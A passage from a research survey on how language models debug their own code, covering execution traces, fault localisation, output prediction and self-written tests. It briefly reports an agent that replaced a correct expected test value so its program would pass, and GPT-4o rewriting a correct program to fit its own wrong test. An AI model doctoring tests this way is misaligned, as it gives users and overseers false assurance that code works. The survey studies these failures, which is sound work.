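| The model could not do the required reasoning or find the right algorithm | 253 |
| The model misread the task | 88 |
| The program mishandled values over a long computation | 77 |

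The first two causes account for 82% of the programs, and a trace would probably not have revealed either. Yao and colleagues suggest that runtime values might help with the rest. But these programs were still failing after up to five rounds of repair, so slips were probably more common among the original failures.

### A separate model that names the line

Yao and colleagues also tested whether information about a fault's location helps a model that already has the test results. Their method, FLARE, locates faults with a small separate model, trained on 10,504 faulty programs from 11 language models. The small model uses the code and the probability the code-writing model assigned to each piece, and ranks the lines by how likely they are to be faulty. The language model then repairs the program using the test results and a suspicious line.

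On 100 failed LiveCodeBench programs, the small model ranked the faulty line first in 67 cases. A language model asked to find the line from the code succeeded in 51. Both figures are far below the 98.2% to 99.9% that Daxerer and colleagues measured with current models and planted faults. The failures here were real, and a program built on the wrong algorithm may have no single line to correct.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, solved when it made one repair per round.

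| Information for each repair | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | 50.3 | 53.8 |
| Suspicious line | 50.9 | 50.4 |
| Both | 54.9 | 58.5 |

Naming a line raised the model's score by 4.6 and 4.7 points over test results alone, even though the named line was often wrong. This supports the claim that a failed test omits useful information about the fault's location. It doesn't show that a trace would supply that information, because no condition included one.

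FLARE also helped newer models. With one repair per round, GLM-5.1 solved 81.1% of LiveCodeBench using FLARE and 69.7% using Self-Debugging. The gain was under 2 percentage points for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, perhaps because a weaker model is less able to fix a fault even when given its correct location.

Another model chose the line, so these gains are not evidence that the writing model diagnoses its own faults well. But the choice was based partly on the writing model's own probabilities, so its uncertainty may help locate a fault that its written explanation misses. The method does not work with commercial models whose providers withhold those probabilities.

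### The same message with and without a trace

In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025) made the comparison missing from the Breakpoint Debugging experiment. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same faulty programs and failing tests, once with an execution trace and once without. The programs came from students (Refactory), a large collection of submitted solutions (RunBugRun), and a Java version of HumanEval with planted faults. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed all the tests.

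| Programs | GPT-3.5, message | GPT-3.5, with trace | GPT-4, message | GPT-4, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactory | 52.5 | 50.9 | 79.1 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval-Java | 38.0 | 33.4 | 49.3 | 51.1 |
| RunBugRun | 46.5 | 44.5 | 52.9 | 55.8 |

The trace raised the score in two of the six comparisons, both with GPT-4, and lowered it in the other four. This would make sense if GPT-4, the stronger model, could use more of the information, but its lower score on the students' programs doesn't fit that explanation.

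The length of the traces may be part of the problem. Some had more than 10,000 entries, and the researchers had to cut off prompts that were too long. On two of the three sets, failed repairs tended to have longer traces than successful ones, but the programs with long traces may simply have been harder to repair.

Haque and colleagues then had a version of GPT-4 shorten each trace for use in program repair. The shortened traces beat the message alone in four of the six comparisons. On HumanEval-Java, GPT-4's score rose to 57.2%. But choosing which values matter for a repair is already part of the diagnosis, so brevity may not explain all of the gain.

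Writing the full trace as comments beside the code gave lower scores than listing it separately in four of the six comparisons. Breakpoint Debugging also puts values in comments beside the code, but it shortens long sequences, whereas this version printed the whole history of a loop beside each line. The number of values may therefore matter more than where they appear.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, reached a more negative conclusion. They tested four trace formats with seven models, most of them small, on easy LiveCodeBench problems. The models used the traces either to repair programs or to choose among finished ones. In 36 of 56 comparisons, adding a trace did not improve the score. The best format listed only the variables that had changed, and it matched or beat using no trace in 11 of 14 comparisons. Training models on traces also helped little.

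This is weak evidence against traces. In eight of the comparisons, the model already solved every problem without traces, so its score could not rise. Most of the reported scores are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the test set had only 26 problems and that a single problem would move a score by almost 4 points.

Other papers report success with traces. On Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects, *From Guessing to Seeing* reports 224 correct repairs with GPT-3.5, more than several systems built on GPT-4. But the system's agents also propose different repairs and debate them, so we can't tell from the total how much the runtime values helped.

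A short record of the run can also leave out what matters. Some traditional methods rank lines by how often failing tests execute them compared with passing tests. Line 4 of `sum_even` runs for every list that isn't empty, whether the test passes or fails, so this count gives little reason to suspect it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared language models with these methods on beginners' programs. All six closed models located faults more accurately than the traditional methods.

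### Choosing evidence for an explanation

Evidence other than traces can also crowd a prompt. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) tried 93 combinations of evidence on 12 real faults they had translated from Java to Python. The evidence included the code, the failing test, the error message, the documentation, and several kinds of *slice*, a selection of lines connected to the failure. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each wrote explanations of the faults from these combinations. The researchers scored the explanations on six criteria, including whether they identified the problem and described how it caused the failure.

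For DeepSeek and Grok, adding the code or the failing test improved the explanations most. Adding documentation lowered DeepSeek's average score by about half a point out of six. GPT-5 mini benefited mainly from slices, so the best evidence to include depended on the model.

Each model then repaired the program with its explanation in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed the test that had failed, for each of three kinds of evidence used in the explanation.

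| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6 | 35.2 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0 | 34.1 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.7 | 37.6 | 71.0 |

DeepSeek's repairs succeeded much less often when based on the worst explanations than when it had no explanation. This suggests that a bad explanation can make a repair less likely to succeed, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Hard faults probably lead to both bad explanations and bad repairs, and the same model wrote, scored and used each explanation. Olausson and colleagues changed only the explanation, so their experiment is better evidence that explanations affect repairs. Porbeck and colleagues add that supplying more evidence doesn't reliably produce a better explanation.

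### Debuggers and current models

Stronger models may need less help from a trace because they can simulate more of the run. Daxerer and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by letting agents run short programs and step through them in a debugger, without showing them the failing tests. When instructed to use these tools, Luna 6 located 0.7 percentage points more faults and Qwen 3.8 located 0.3 points more. Sol 6.1 had already located 99.9% of faults without running anything and did not improve.

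The researchers also rewrote the programs in confusing ways that did not change their behaviour. On these versions, the tools added 2.1 points for Luna 6 and 1.3 for Qwen 3.8, removing more than 60% of each agent's errors. In many of the new errors, the agents blamed a condition containing a double negative. Running the program shows that such a condition works, so recorded values can correct this misreading of the code. With the tools, the agents used 15 to 27 times as many tokens.

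The agents got most of the benefit without a debugger. When the tools were optional, they used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 usually ran short scripts instead, while Luna 6 mostly read the code without running it. Luna 6 still gained 1.5 points and Qwen 3.8 gained 1.3.

Daxerer and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on deliberately obscured LeetCode programs. Access to runtime tools raised Qwen 3.6's repair rate from 78.0% to 94.8%, but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%. This seems to conflict with the BigCodeBench result, where the trace's advantage over resampling grew with model size. However, Adnan and Kuhn tested each model on tasks it had repeatedly failed, whereas a planted fault in a short program is now easy for a strong model. Current models may still benefit from recorded values on programs they get wrong themselves.

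Larger repositories leave more room for improvement, but a debugger may not be the best way to get runtime values. Daxerer and colleagues report that in tests with *debug-gym* (2025), an environment for debugging agents, access to Python's debugger lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised those of o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Pdb or Not to Be*. They compared two agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. One agent debugged through a command shell, where it could run code and add print statements. The other had a debugger and could run only limited scripts. Both used the same models and had the same budget, and each worked through the whole benchmark three times.

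With Nemotron-3-Ultra, the shell agent solved 56.7% of the problems per run and the debugger agent 49.6%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 56.7% and 40.3%. The two agents seemed to solve different problems when the researchers compared single runs, but two runs of the same agent also solve different problems by chance. To allow for this, they calculated how often a pair of runs would contain at least one success. If the shell agent failed a problem in $f_s$ of its three runs and the debugger agent failed it in $f_d$, the probability that a mixed pair succeeds is

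$$1 - \frac{f_s}{3} \times \frac{f_d}{3}$$

Averaged over all the problems, one debugger run paired with one shell run solved 60.3% with Nemotron and 60.0% with GPT-OSS. Two shell runs together solved 62.7% and 64.7%, respectively, so the debugger did not add enough different solutions to justify replacing the second shell run. Magnuson and colleagues note that the 33 problems only InspectCoder solved were also identified by comparing single runs, so chance may explain some of them.

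The shell agent could print runtime values too, so the result doesn't show that they are useless. The models may have had more training with shells than with debuggers, and neither model is among the strongest current ones. Inspecting a run might also matter more for problems that need large changes, and few of the problems tested did.

### Finding the relevant lines in production logs

In a running service, someone has to find the useful values before a model can interpret them. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) used OpenRCA, a benchmark of failures in systems made of many cooperating services. Half an hour of measurements, logs and request records came to about 2 gigabytes, far more than a model can read at once. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a similar difficulty at companies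 that test physical devices, where the evidence may be spread across several devices and periods of time.

Gopal and Krishnan used fixed thresholds to extract unusual measurements, then gave GPT-5.2 the same extracted evidence in every condition. Given a prompt with five steps of analysis, the model fully solved 11 of 78 cases from one deployment. Adding rules about which patterns indicate which fault, drawn from failures on a different deployment, raised the total to 28. Rules written from only the fault names and the types of measurement raised it from 11 to 15. Most of the benefit of the rules therefore came from knowledge of how the faults appear in the data, not from more data about the failure. The five steps may have reduced the number of cases the model solved, since it solved 22 with neither the steps nor the rules, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction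 for multiple comparisons.

The researchers also gave a second agent the correct answers and asked it to find supporting evidence. In some failed cases, the evidence was present, but the first agent had not followed it. Evidence is easier to find when the answer is known, so this check probably overstates how often the first agent could have found it. Still, these failures illustrate, on a much larger scale than a failed unit test, that a model can have information available without being able to use it.

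Researchers disagree about whether a model should search the logs itself. *EviRCA* (2026) argues that letting a model explore them freely is costly and unstable, so it uses ordinary software to extract the evidence and the model only reasons about it. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), agents that kept searching as they learned more named the right cause in 78% to 80% of cases, compared with 47% for OpenRCA's more constrained agent. A version running on a Claude Sonnet model reached 90%. The two studies use different systems and benchmarks, so they don't settle which approach is better.

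The 90% also measures only whether the agents identified the right cause, and they were much worse at tracing how the failure spread between services. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a similar finding from OpenRCA 2.0, where many correct answers lacked support in the evidence. The agents had not written the services, so these are not tests of self-diagnosis. But a model reading long logs from its own program would face the same search, and could identify the right component without identifying why it failed.

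## Whether a model can say what its own program does

A model without a trace must work out the values itself. Its explanation of the output can be false because it follows the loop in `sum_even` but adds incorrectly, or because it assumes that the function does what its name suggests.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose that a model predicts each step of a run correctly with probability $p$, and that its mistakes are independent. The probability that it gets all $n$ steps right is $p^n$. With 98% accuracy per step and 50 steps, that is

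$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so almost two thirds of its explanations contain at least one error. To get all 50 steps right nine times in ten, the model would need 99.8% accuracy per step.

A wrong value usually makes later values wrong too. If the model gives `total` as 2 after the first element instead of 1, every later total is too high. But an error can disappear if the program overwrites the value or never uses it, so a model can predict the right output from an explanation that contains a wrong intermediate value. Accumulated errors may be why model-written traces lowered scores as often as they raised them in the Self-Debugging experiments.

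### Describing the plan instead of the program

*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a false explanation that involved no arithmetic. A function is meant to check whether the brackets in a text match, but its first lines return `False` whenever the text contains a closing bracket, so it returns `False` for `()`. GPT-4's answer acknowledged the closing bracket but said the condition didn't apply because the bracket came after an opening one. The code has no such exception, so the answer described what a working bracket checker would do rather than what this function does.

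This kind of error is harder to catch than a slip, because the model often arrives at the value the test expects.

Names and comments are likely sources of the mistake. *CodeCrash* (2025) inserts plausible but false comments into programs to test how models cope with them. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) asked a model to describe recorded runs in words. Although the model had the real values, they warned it in the prompt that bugs could make the code "NOT do what the names suggest".

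### Plausible wrong programs in 2024

Gu and colleagues tested how well models understood programs that were subtly wrong. They sampled programs from CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder and kept incorrect ones that passed a weak check. A HumanEval program had to pass at least 10% of an extended set of tests. A LeetCode program had to run to the end within the time limit. A program for ODEX, a set of tasks that use Python libraries, only had to be valid Python and shorter than 500 characters. They called the incorrect programs *counterfeits* and mixed them with an equal number of correct ones.

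CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 distinguished correct programs from counterfeits about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of their errors were counterfeits that they judged correct. GPT-4 scored about 80%. In one of its errors, it noticed that a program ignored capital letters, but assumed that the input would contain none and judged the program correct.

The researchers then removed the task descriptions and asked the models what the programs would return. The models did much worse when a counterfeit's output was wrong than when it was right. In those cases, models other than GPT-4 often predicted the output of a correct program, sometimes more often than they predicted the counterfeit's actual output. They had seen only the code, so they must have inferred its purpose from the names and structure.

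When asked to repair a program, the models were told only that it had failed. DeepSeek-Coder's repairs did better than newly sampled programs on 35 of 81 HumanEval problems. In the other settings, newly sampled programs did better than repairs on a large majority of problems. These success rates are now of historical interest, and GPT-4 was already much less prone to the errors than the other models.

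### CRUXEval and a harder successor

CRUXEval, which Alex Gu and other researchers released in 2024, was the main early test of output prediction. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In one task, the model must predict a function's output for a given input, and in the other it must find an input that produces a given output. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the functions as simple enough for an undergraduate programmer to work through mentally.

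Models trained on recorded runs scored around 85% on an output prediction benchmark in early 2026. The benchmark is easy for an agent that can run code. *Codoku* (2026) reports that such an agent, using GLM 5.2, solved all 1,600 tasks, each within five minutes.

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built a harder test from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to contest problems. Each of its 400 cases has one input that leads to a short run and one that leads to a longer run, and the model predicts the output for both. For the longer run, it also predicts the values of several variables at a point inside a loop and again just after the loop ends. In one case, a loop repeats 5 times in the short run and 1,002 times in the longer one. The models could not run any code. The table gives the percentage of correct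 answers.

| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

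Reasoning made the largest difference. A model that answers without reasoning first gets most of these programs wrong, so its immediate answer about what a program does deserves much less trust than one it has worked through. Even the best model gave the wrong output for almost a quarter of the long runs. On 30 inputs to a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, it answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other models got none right.

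The drop from short to long runs is consistent with accumulating errors, but the formula $p^n$ is too simple to explain it. A model would need 99.97% accuracy on each repetition to follow 1,002 of them without error 77% of the time. Doubling the length of a Python run raised the odds of an error by only about 5% when Chen, Bucur and colleagues controlled for the model, the kind of question and the amount of data the program held, and that increase could be due to chance. They note that a model may recognise the algorithm or derive a formula for the result instead of following every step. The longer inputs also led to different branches and larger numbers, so length may not be the main cause of the drop.

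A model that uses such a shortcut may predict the output correctly without being able to trace how the program reached it. That would fit the lower scores on questions about the variables' values, although those questions were also harder because every value had to be right.

### Training a model to predict its own test results

Maimon and colleagues trained models to simulate programs step by step. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), which has 32 billion parameters and had already learned from recorded program runs.

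1. The researchers ran about 30 million ordinary Python functions and 35,000 solutions to contest problems, recording the variables' values line by line.
2. Another model turned each record into a plain-English explanation of the run. The researchers discarded explanations that ended with the wrong output.
3. The Qwen models and CWM learned to write such explanations.
4. They then practised predicting the output of contest programs, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one. Some versions also practised solving the contest problems.

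The plain-English explanations raised the smaller Qwen model's CRUXEval score from 37.5% to 68.0% and the larger one's from 48.5% to 75.5%. After the full training, CWM's accuracy at predicting the results of visible tests on its own programs rose from 57.7% to 80.2% on CodeContests and from 68.6% to 86.5% on LiveCodeBench.

The filter and the reward check only the final output, so a model can also learn from explanations with wrong intermediate steps. One explanation printed in the paper reaches the correct output even though it says that a running value increases by 1 at each step, when the value stays at 1 throughout.

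To repair its program, the trained CWM predicts the output for each visible test, compares it with the expected output, and either submits the program or writes a new one. It makes each prediction in a separate prompt that contains the program and the input but not the task or the expected output. This avoids the weakness of LPW's derivations, which the model writes while it can see the expected output. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on hidden tests.

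| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One program, from a version trained only to solve problems | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Repair with predicted outputs | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Repair with real outputs | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Predicted outputs gave about half the gain of real ones. On CodeContests, the repairs fixed 10.4% of the first programs and broke 5.0%, judged by hidden tests. The budgets in this comparison were unequal, because the repair loop wrote an average of 3.3 programs per problem. The researchers also had the model write up to ten fresh programs and submit the one it predicted would pass the most visible tests. Choosing among ten programs worked better than repair, and the researchers think this is because repair kept the model too close to its first attempt.

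Without the special training, the same loop lowered Qwen3 32B's solve rate by 10.6 points on CodeContests and 20.1 points on LiveCodeBench, compared with a single program. Maimon and colleagues found that the model often mispredicted the outputs and ignored the feedback.

### Text, long runs and invented lines

Even a model built to simulate programs makes some errors. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined the original CWM, which writes out each line of a run followed by the variables' values. CWM scored 85.0% on CRUXEval. Text strings made up 46% of the expected outputs but 73% of those the model got wrong.

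Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. `-.` is one token when it stands alone, but in `a-.-.b` the same characters fall into different tokens. When a program splits the longer text at every `-.`, the model may fail to find the separator. Models also fail on sequences of text operations more often than they would if the errors were independent. CWM got single operations right 95.3% of the time, so independent errors would let it get five in a row right about 79% of the time, but it did so only 25% of the time. It got all 70 test programs right when they had the same nested structure but used numbers, lists or other data instead of text.

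Long runs cause two further problems. A trace that lists the variables after every line can exceed the model's token limit, which happened in 0.8% of CRUXEval cases and 4.1% of HumanEval cases. The model can also write down a command that isn't the next one in the program. Rahmani tested CWM on programs that rearranged the values of five variables up to 128 times. Its accuracy collapsed after 64 rearrangements, mostly because of this error. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps.

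A false step in a model-written trace may be a misquotation of the code rather than a calculation error. Anyone can check for this by comparing each quoted line with the program.

### Predicting what a debugger would show

Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained models to skip ahead through a program's run, as people usually do when debugging long programs. The model receives the code, the current state of the run and a debugger command, such as "step over this function call" or "continue to line 12". It predicts where the program will stop next and what values its variables will have there. It does this without running the code, unlike Adnan and Kuhn's Breakpoint Debugging.

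A version of CWM trained on these commands predicted the exact next state more than 90% of the time for each of the main commands. On CRUXEval, it predicted 83.2% of outputs correctly when the prompt named the line that returns the result, and 77.9% when it didn't. The model reliably predicted the next line of code, and most of its errors were in the variables' values. Its accuracy fell as it skipped more of the run.

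The model can also work backwards from a state to values that could have led to it. That might help trace a wrong result to its cause, but Beck and colleagues didn't test repair or fault localisation.

### Predicting an output without finding the fault

A model can correctly predict that `sum_even` returns 4 without understanding what is wrong, and the prediction gives no information beyond what the failed test already shows.

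In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), three models correctly predicted that a five-line program was invalid because it took a remainder after division by zero, but one of them named an unrelated rule when asked which rule of the language the program broke. CodeGemma made a similar error in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025). The function it was given joins the first letters of "an" and "apple" into "aa", compares the result with the acronym "a", and returns `False`. CodeGemma predicted `False`, but its explanation was that the function checks whether every word starts with the first letter of the acronym. That check would have returned `True`.

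Training can also greatly improve a model's ability to predict program output without improving its ability to repair code. Chen, Bucur and colleagues cite an experiment by the developers of CWM, who added recorded program runs to the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. Its score on CRUXEval, which tests output prediction, rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, while the share of real software problems it solved on SWE-bench Verified went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Fixing those problems requires much more than finding a fault, so the model may still have become better at diagnosis.

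A model can also find a fault by comparing a single line with the task, without simulating the run. The agents in Daxerer and colleagues' experiment may have found many planted faults this way.

### A model's own code and other models' code

A model might be worse at judging its own code, because whatever led it to write a mistake could also lead it to overlook the mistake. Gu and colleagues looked for this and found no evidence. The models they tested judged and executed their own counterfeits about as well as those of other models. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT-3.5 overrated its own functions by 0.13 points on average and those of CodeLlama 7B by 0.14. Only GPT-4 slightly favoured its own functions.

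In comparisons like these, a model's preference for a coding style can look like a preference for its own code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed models pairs of solutions without saying who wrote them. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own solution to DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred Claude's in 63.4% of the same pairs. They then removed the comments and other documentation and gave the variables neutral names. After that, Claude chose its own solution in 47.8% of the remaining pairs and Gemini chose Claude's in 48.9%, so the original preference was probably for well-documented code.

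A model can judge its own code less accurately when it rates the code in the same conversation in which it wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for real software problems and rate how likely each fix was to be correct. GPT-5 rated a working fix above a faulty one 99% of the time when it saw its fixes in a new conversation, 92% when it rated them later in the conversation in which it had written them, and 89% when it wrote and rated them in a single reply. In the last two cases, its ratings rose mainly for faulty fixes. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes under the same arrangements and stayed at 99%.

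The last comparison changes the judge as well as the author, but tests with other pairs of models gave a similar pattern. In a related experiment on insecure code, telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The problem seems to come from continuing a conversation in which the model has already given an answer. None of the models had to explain what the code did, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about explanations of output. Still, it is a good reason to ask for an explanation in a new conversation, as Maimon and colleagues did for predictions.

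Starting a new conversation doesn't help if the model would repeat the same misunderstanding. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, but not programming. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from a different model family. If the same holds for code, a second model would be most useful for judging whether a program does what the task asks.

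### When the program can run

If a computer can run the program, a trace from the same code and input should settle any disagreement about what the program did. Predicting a run is useful mainly when a real run would be slow or impossible. Maimon and colleagues, for example, mention machine-learning tasks that take up to nine hours.

To judge what its program should have done, a model still needs the task or a trusted expected value, and it may give up that value too easily. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), an agent using Kimi K3 wrote a program to simulate how a material hardens under load. The agent had the correct value for the stress in one of its tests, but the program computed a different one, and the agent replaced the correct value with a calculation that matched the program's output.

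## When the test is wrong and not the code

Most of the experiments so far gave the model correct tests. In everyday programming there may be no tests, so a model that has to check its program must make up both the inputs and the expected outputs. These *self-written tests* can be wrong. When one fails, it shows only that the program's output differs from the expected value, and the model still has to work out whether to change the program or the test.

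Take the repaired version of `sum_even`, which accepts a number if its remainder is 0, and suppose that the model writes this test for it:

```python
assert sum_even([-2, 3, 4]) == 6
```

The even numbers are -2 and 4, so the right answer is 2. The model left out the minus sign when it worked out the sum. The resulting message, expected 6 but returned 2, looks just like one about a real fault. A model that acts on it could change line 5 to `total += abs(n)`, which ignores minus signs. The new program would be wrong but would pass both this test and the earlier one with `[1, 2, 3, 4]`.

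A model can also misread the task and make the same mistake in both the program and the test. The test then passes, so the model doesn't try to repair the program.

### Repair with ten self-written tests

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured how tests written by a model affect its repair of its own code. They used four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion. Each model wrote a program from the task description, then wrote ten tests from the description alone. If the program failed a test when run, the model received an instruction to fix the bug, along with either the verdict alone or the input, the expected value and the returned value. It had up to two rounds of repair.

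For comparison, the researchers ran the same loop with correct tests. They also ran a version in which the model saw the execution trace for an input it had written itself, but not the expected value or the verdict. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved on the extended benchmark HumanEval+ after two rounds.

| Model | First program | Correct tests, details | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, details | Trace only |
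|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

Revising code with correct tests helped every model, but revising with self-written tests gave every model worse results than keeping its first program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 9 more of the 164 problems with correct tests and 16 fewer with its own. The revision loop was the same in both cases, so the self-written tests caused the drop.

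When the models wrote their own tests, giving them the details of a failed test did more harm than giving them only the pass/fail verdict. This was true for all four models, and also on the extended version of MBPP. A model told only that its program is wrong may review it and write much the same program again, but a wrong expected value gives it a specific incorrect output to match.

In one repair, GPT-4o broke a correct program to make it pass a wrong test. The task was to find the largest index at which an element is smaller than the one before it, and GPT-4o's first program correctly searched from the end of the list. For the list `[5, 4, 3, 2, 1]` it returned 4, but GPT-4o had written a test that expected 1. When told to fix the bug, GPT-4o decided that the function should return the first such index and reversed the search. The new program still gives the right answer for both examples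 in the task description, because neither list has more than one such index. GPT-4o had changed its reading of the task to explain the failure in a way that fitted the test, the program and the examples.

### Errors that cluster by problem

Chen, Tao and colleagues checked the tests the models wrote against the benchmarks' reference solutions. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's inputs were valid, and 89.8% of its expected outputs were correct. But a single wrong value is enough to make a correct program fail, and only 59.2% of GPT-4o's sets of ten tests had none.

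That 59.2% is better than it may look. If each expected value had the same chance of being right, independently of the others, the share of sets with ten correct values would be

$$0.898^{10} \approx 0.34$$

The errors must therefore cluster, with several wrong tests for some problems and none for many others. GPT-4o made about one error per ten tests, and all of the errors were in 41% of the sets, so a flawed set had about 2.5 errors on average. The errors in Qwen2.5-Coder's tests for MBPP clustered even more. It got 77.3% of the expected values right. If its errors were independent, 8% of the sets would be wholly correct, but 44% were.

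Misreading a task would produce clustering, because a model with the wrong rule in mind will apply it in test after test. Some problems also need harder calculations, which would have the same effect, so the figures don't prove that misreading is the cause. Either way, a model can't safely treat several failed tests as independent evidence against its program, because they may all come from one misunderstanding.

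Writing more tests didn't help. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of 10, more of them covered unusual cases, and the share of correct expected values fell to 86.0%. Only 48.2% of the test sets were free of errors. After one round of repair with details, its score on HumanEval+ was 83.5%, versus 84.1% with 10 tests.

### Why most failures were false alarms

It may seem odd that tests with 90% of their values right could do so much harm. The reason lies in the base rates, the shares of programs and of test sets that were correct to begin with. GPT-4o's first program was correct for 87.8% of the HumanEval problems, and its ten tests were all correct for 59.2%. Suppose that these are independent, so that problems with a correct program are no more likely than others to have correct tests. Out of 1,000 problems, the numbers would be:

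| | All ten tests correct | At least one test wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program correct | 519 | 359 |
| Program wrong | 72 | 50 |

A correct program fails any test whose expected value is wrong, so 359 problems produce a false alarm. A wrong program fails a wholly correct set of tests in at most 72 cases, about a fifth as many, and in fewer if the tests miss the fault. Even if all 122 wrong programs fail some test, correct programs account for 359 of the 481 failures, or 75%.

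If a share $p$ of programs is correct, a share $q$ of test sets is entirely correct, and the two are independent, then a correct program is paired with a flawed test set with probability $p(1-q)$, and a wrong program is paired with a correct test set with probability $(1-p)q$. The first case is more likely whenever $p > q$, meaning the model writes a correct program more often than it gets all ten expected values right.

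The calculation makes the strong assumption that errors in the program and errors in the tests are independent. A confusing task can cause both, so bad tests would occur more often with bad programs, and there would be fewer false alarms than calculated. This effect seems to have been small. In the real data, GPT-4o's correct programs failed its own tests on 33.5% of the problems, compared with the calculated 35.9%, and 77% of all failing programs were correct.

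Chen, Tao and colleagues made the same count for the other models and for 450 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The next table gives the percentage of failing programs that were in fact correct.

| Model | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82 | 48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 78 | 32 |

The tests for LiveCodeBench were probably worse than those for HumanEval. Only 30% of GPT-4o's correct LiveCodeBench programs passed the tests it wrote, compared with 62% on HumanEval. But more than half of its LiveCodeBench programs were wrong, so a program that failed was more likely to be wrong, though sometimes the test it failed was wrong too. This may explain the mixed results on these harder problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after two rounds.

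| Model | First program | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, details | Trace only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.8 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.2 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 35.8 | 34.7 | 32.0 | 36.4 |

GPT-4o improved with its own tests, mostly on problems of medium difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score showed no net change with the verdict and fell 6.5 points with the details. The two weaker models scored lower with either, largely because of easy problems, where their first programs were usually right.

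### Repair from the trace alone

Given only the trace, all four models improved on LiveCodeBench and three improved on HumanEval+. Chen, Tao and colleagues conclude that intermediate values let a model avoid the bias of its own tests. In the example with the list `[5, 4, 3, 2, 1]`, GPT-4o checked the trace block by block, found that each step matched the task description, and kept its correct program.

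The gains are very small, though. On LiveCodeBench they are 2 to 7 problems out of 450. On HumanEval+, three models gained one problem each and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost three. Zhong and colleagues had left open whether a model can find a fault from recorded values without knowing that the final result is wrong. These figures suggest that the models of 2024 seldom could. The main advantage of giving them the trace was that it did less harm than giving them a wrong expected value.

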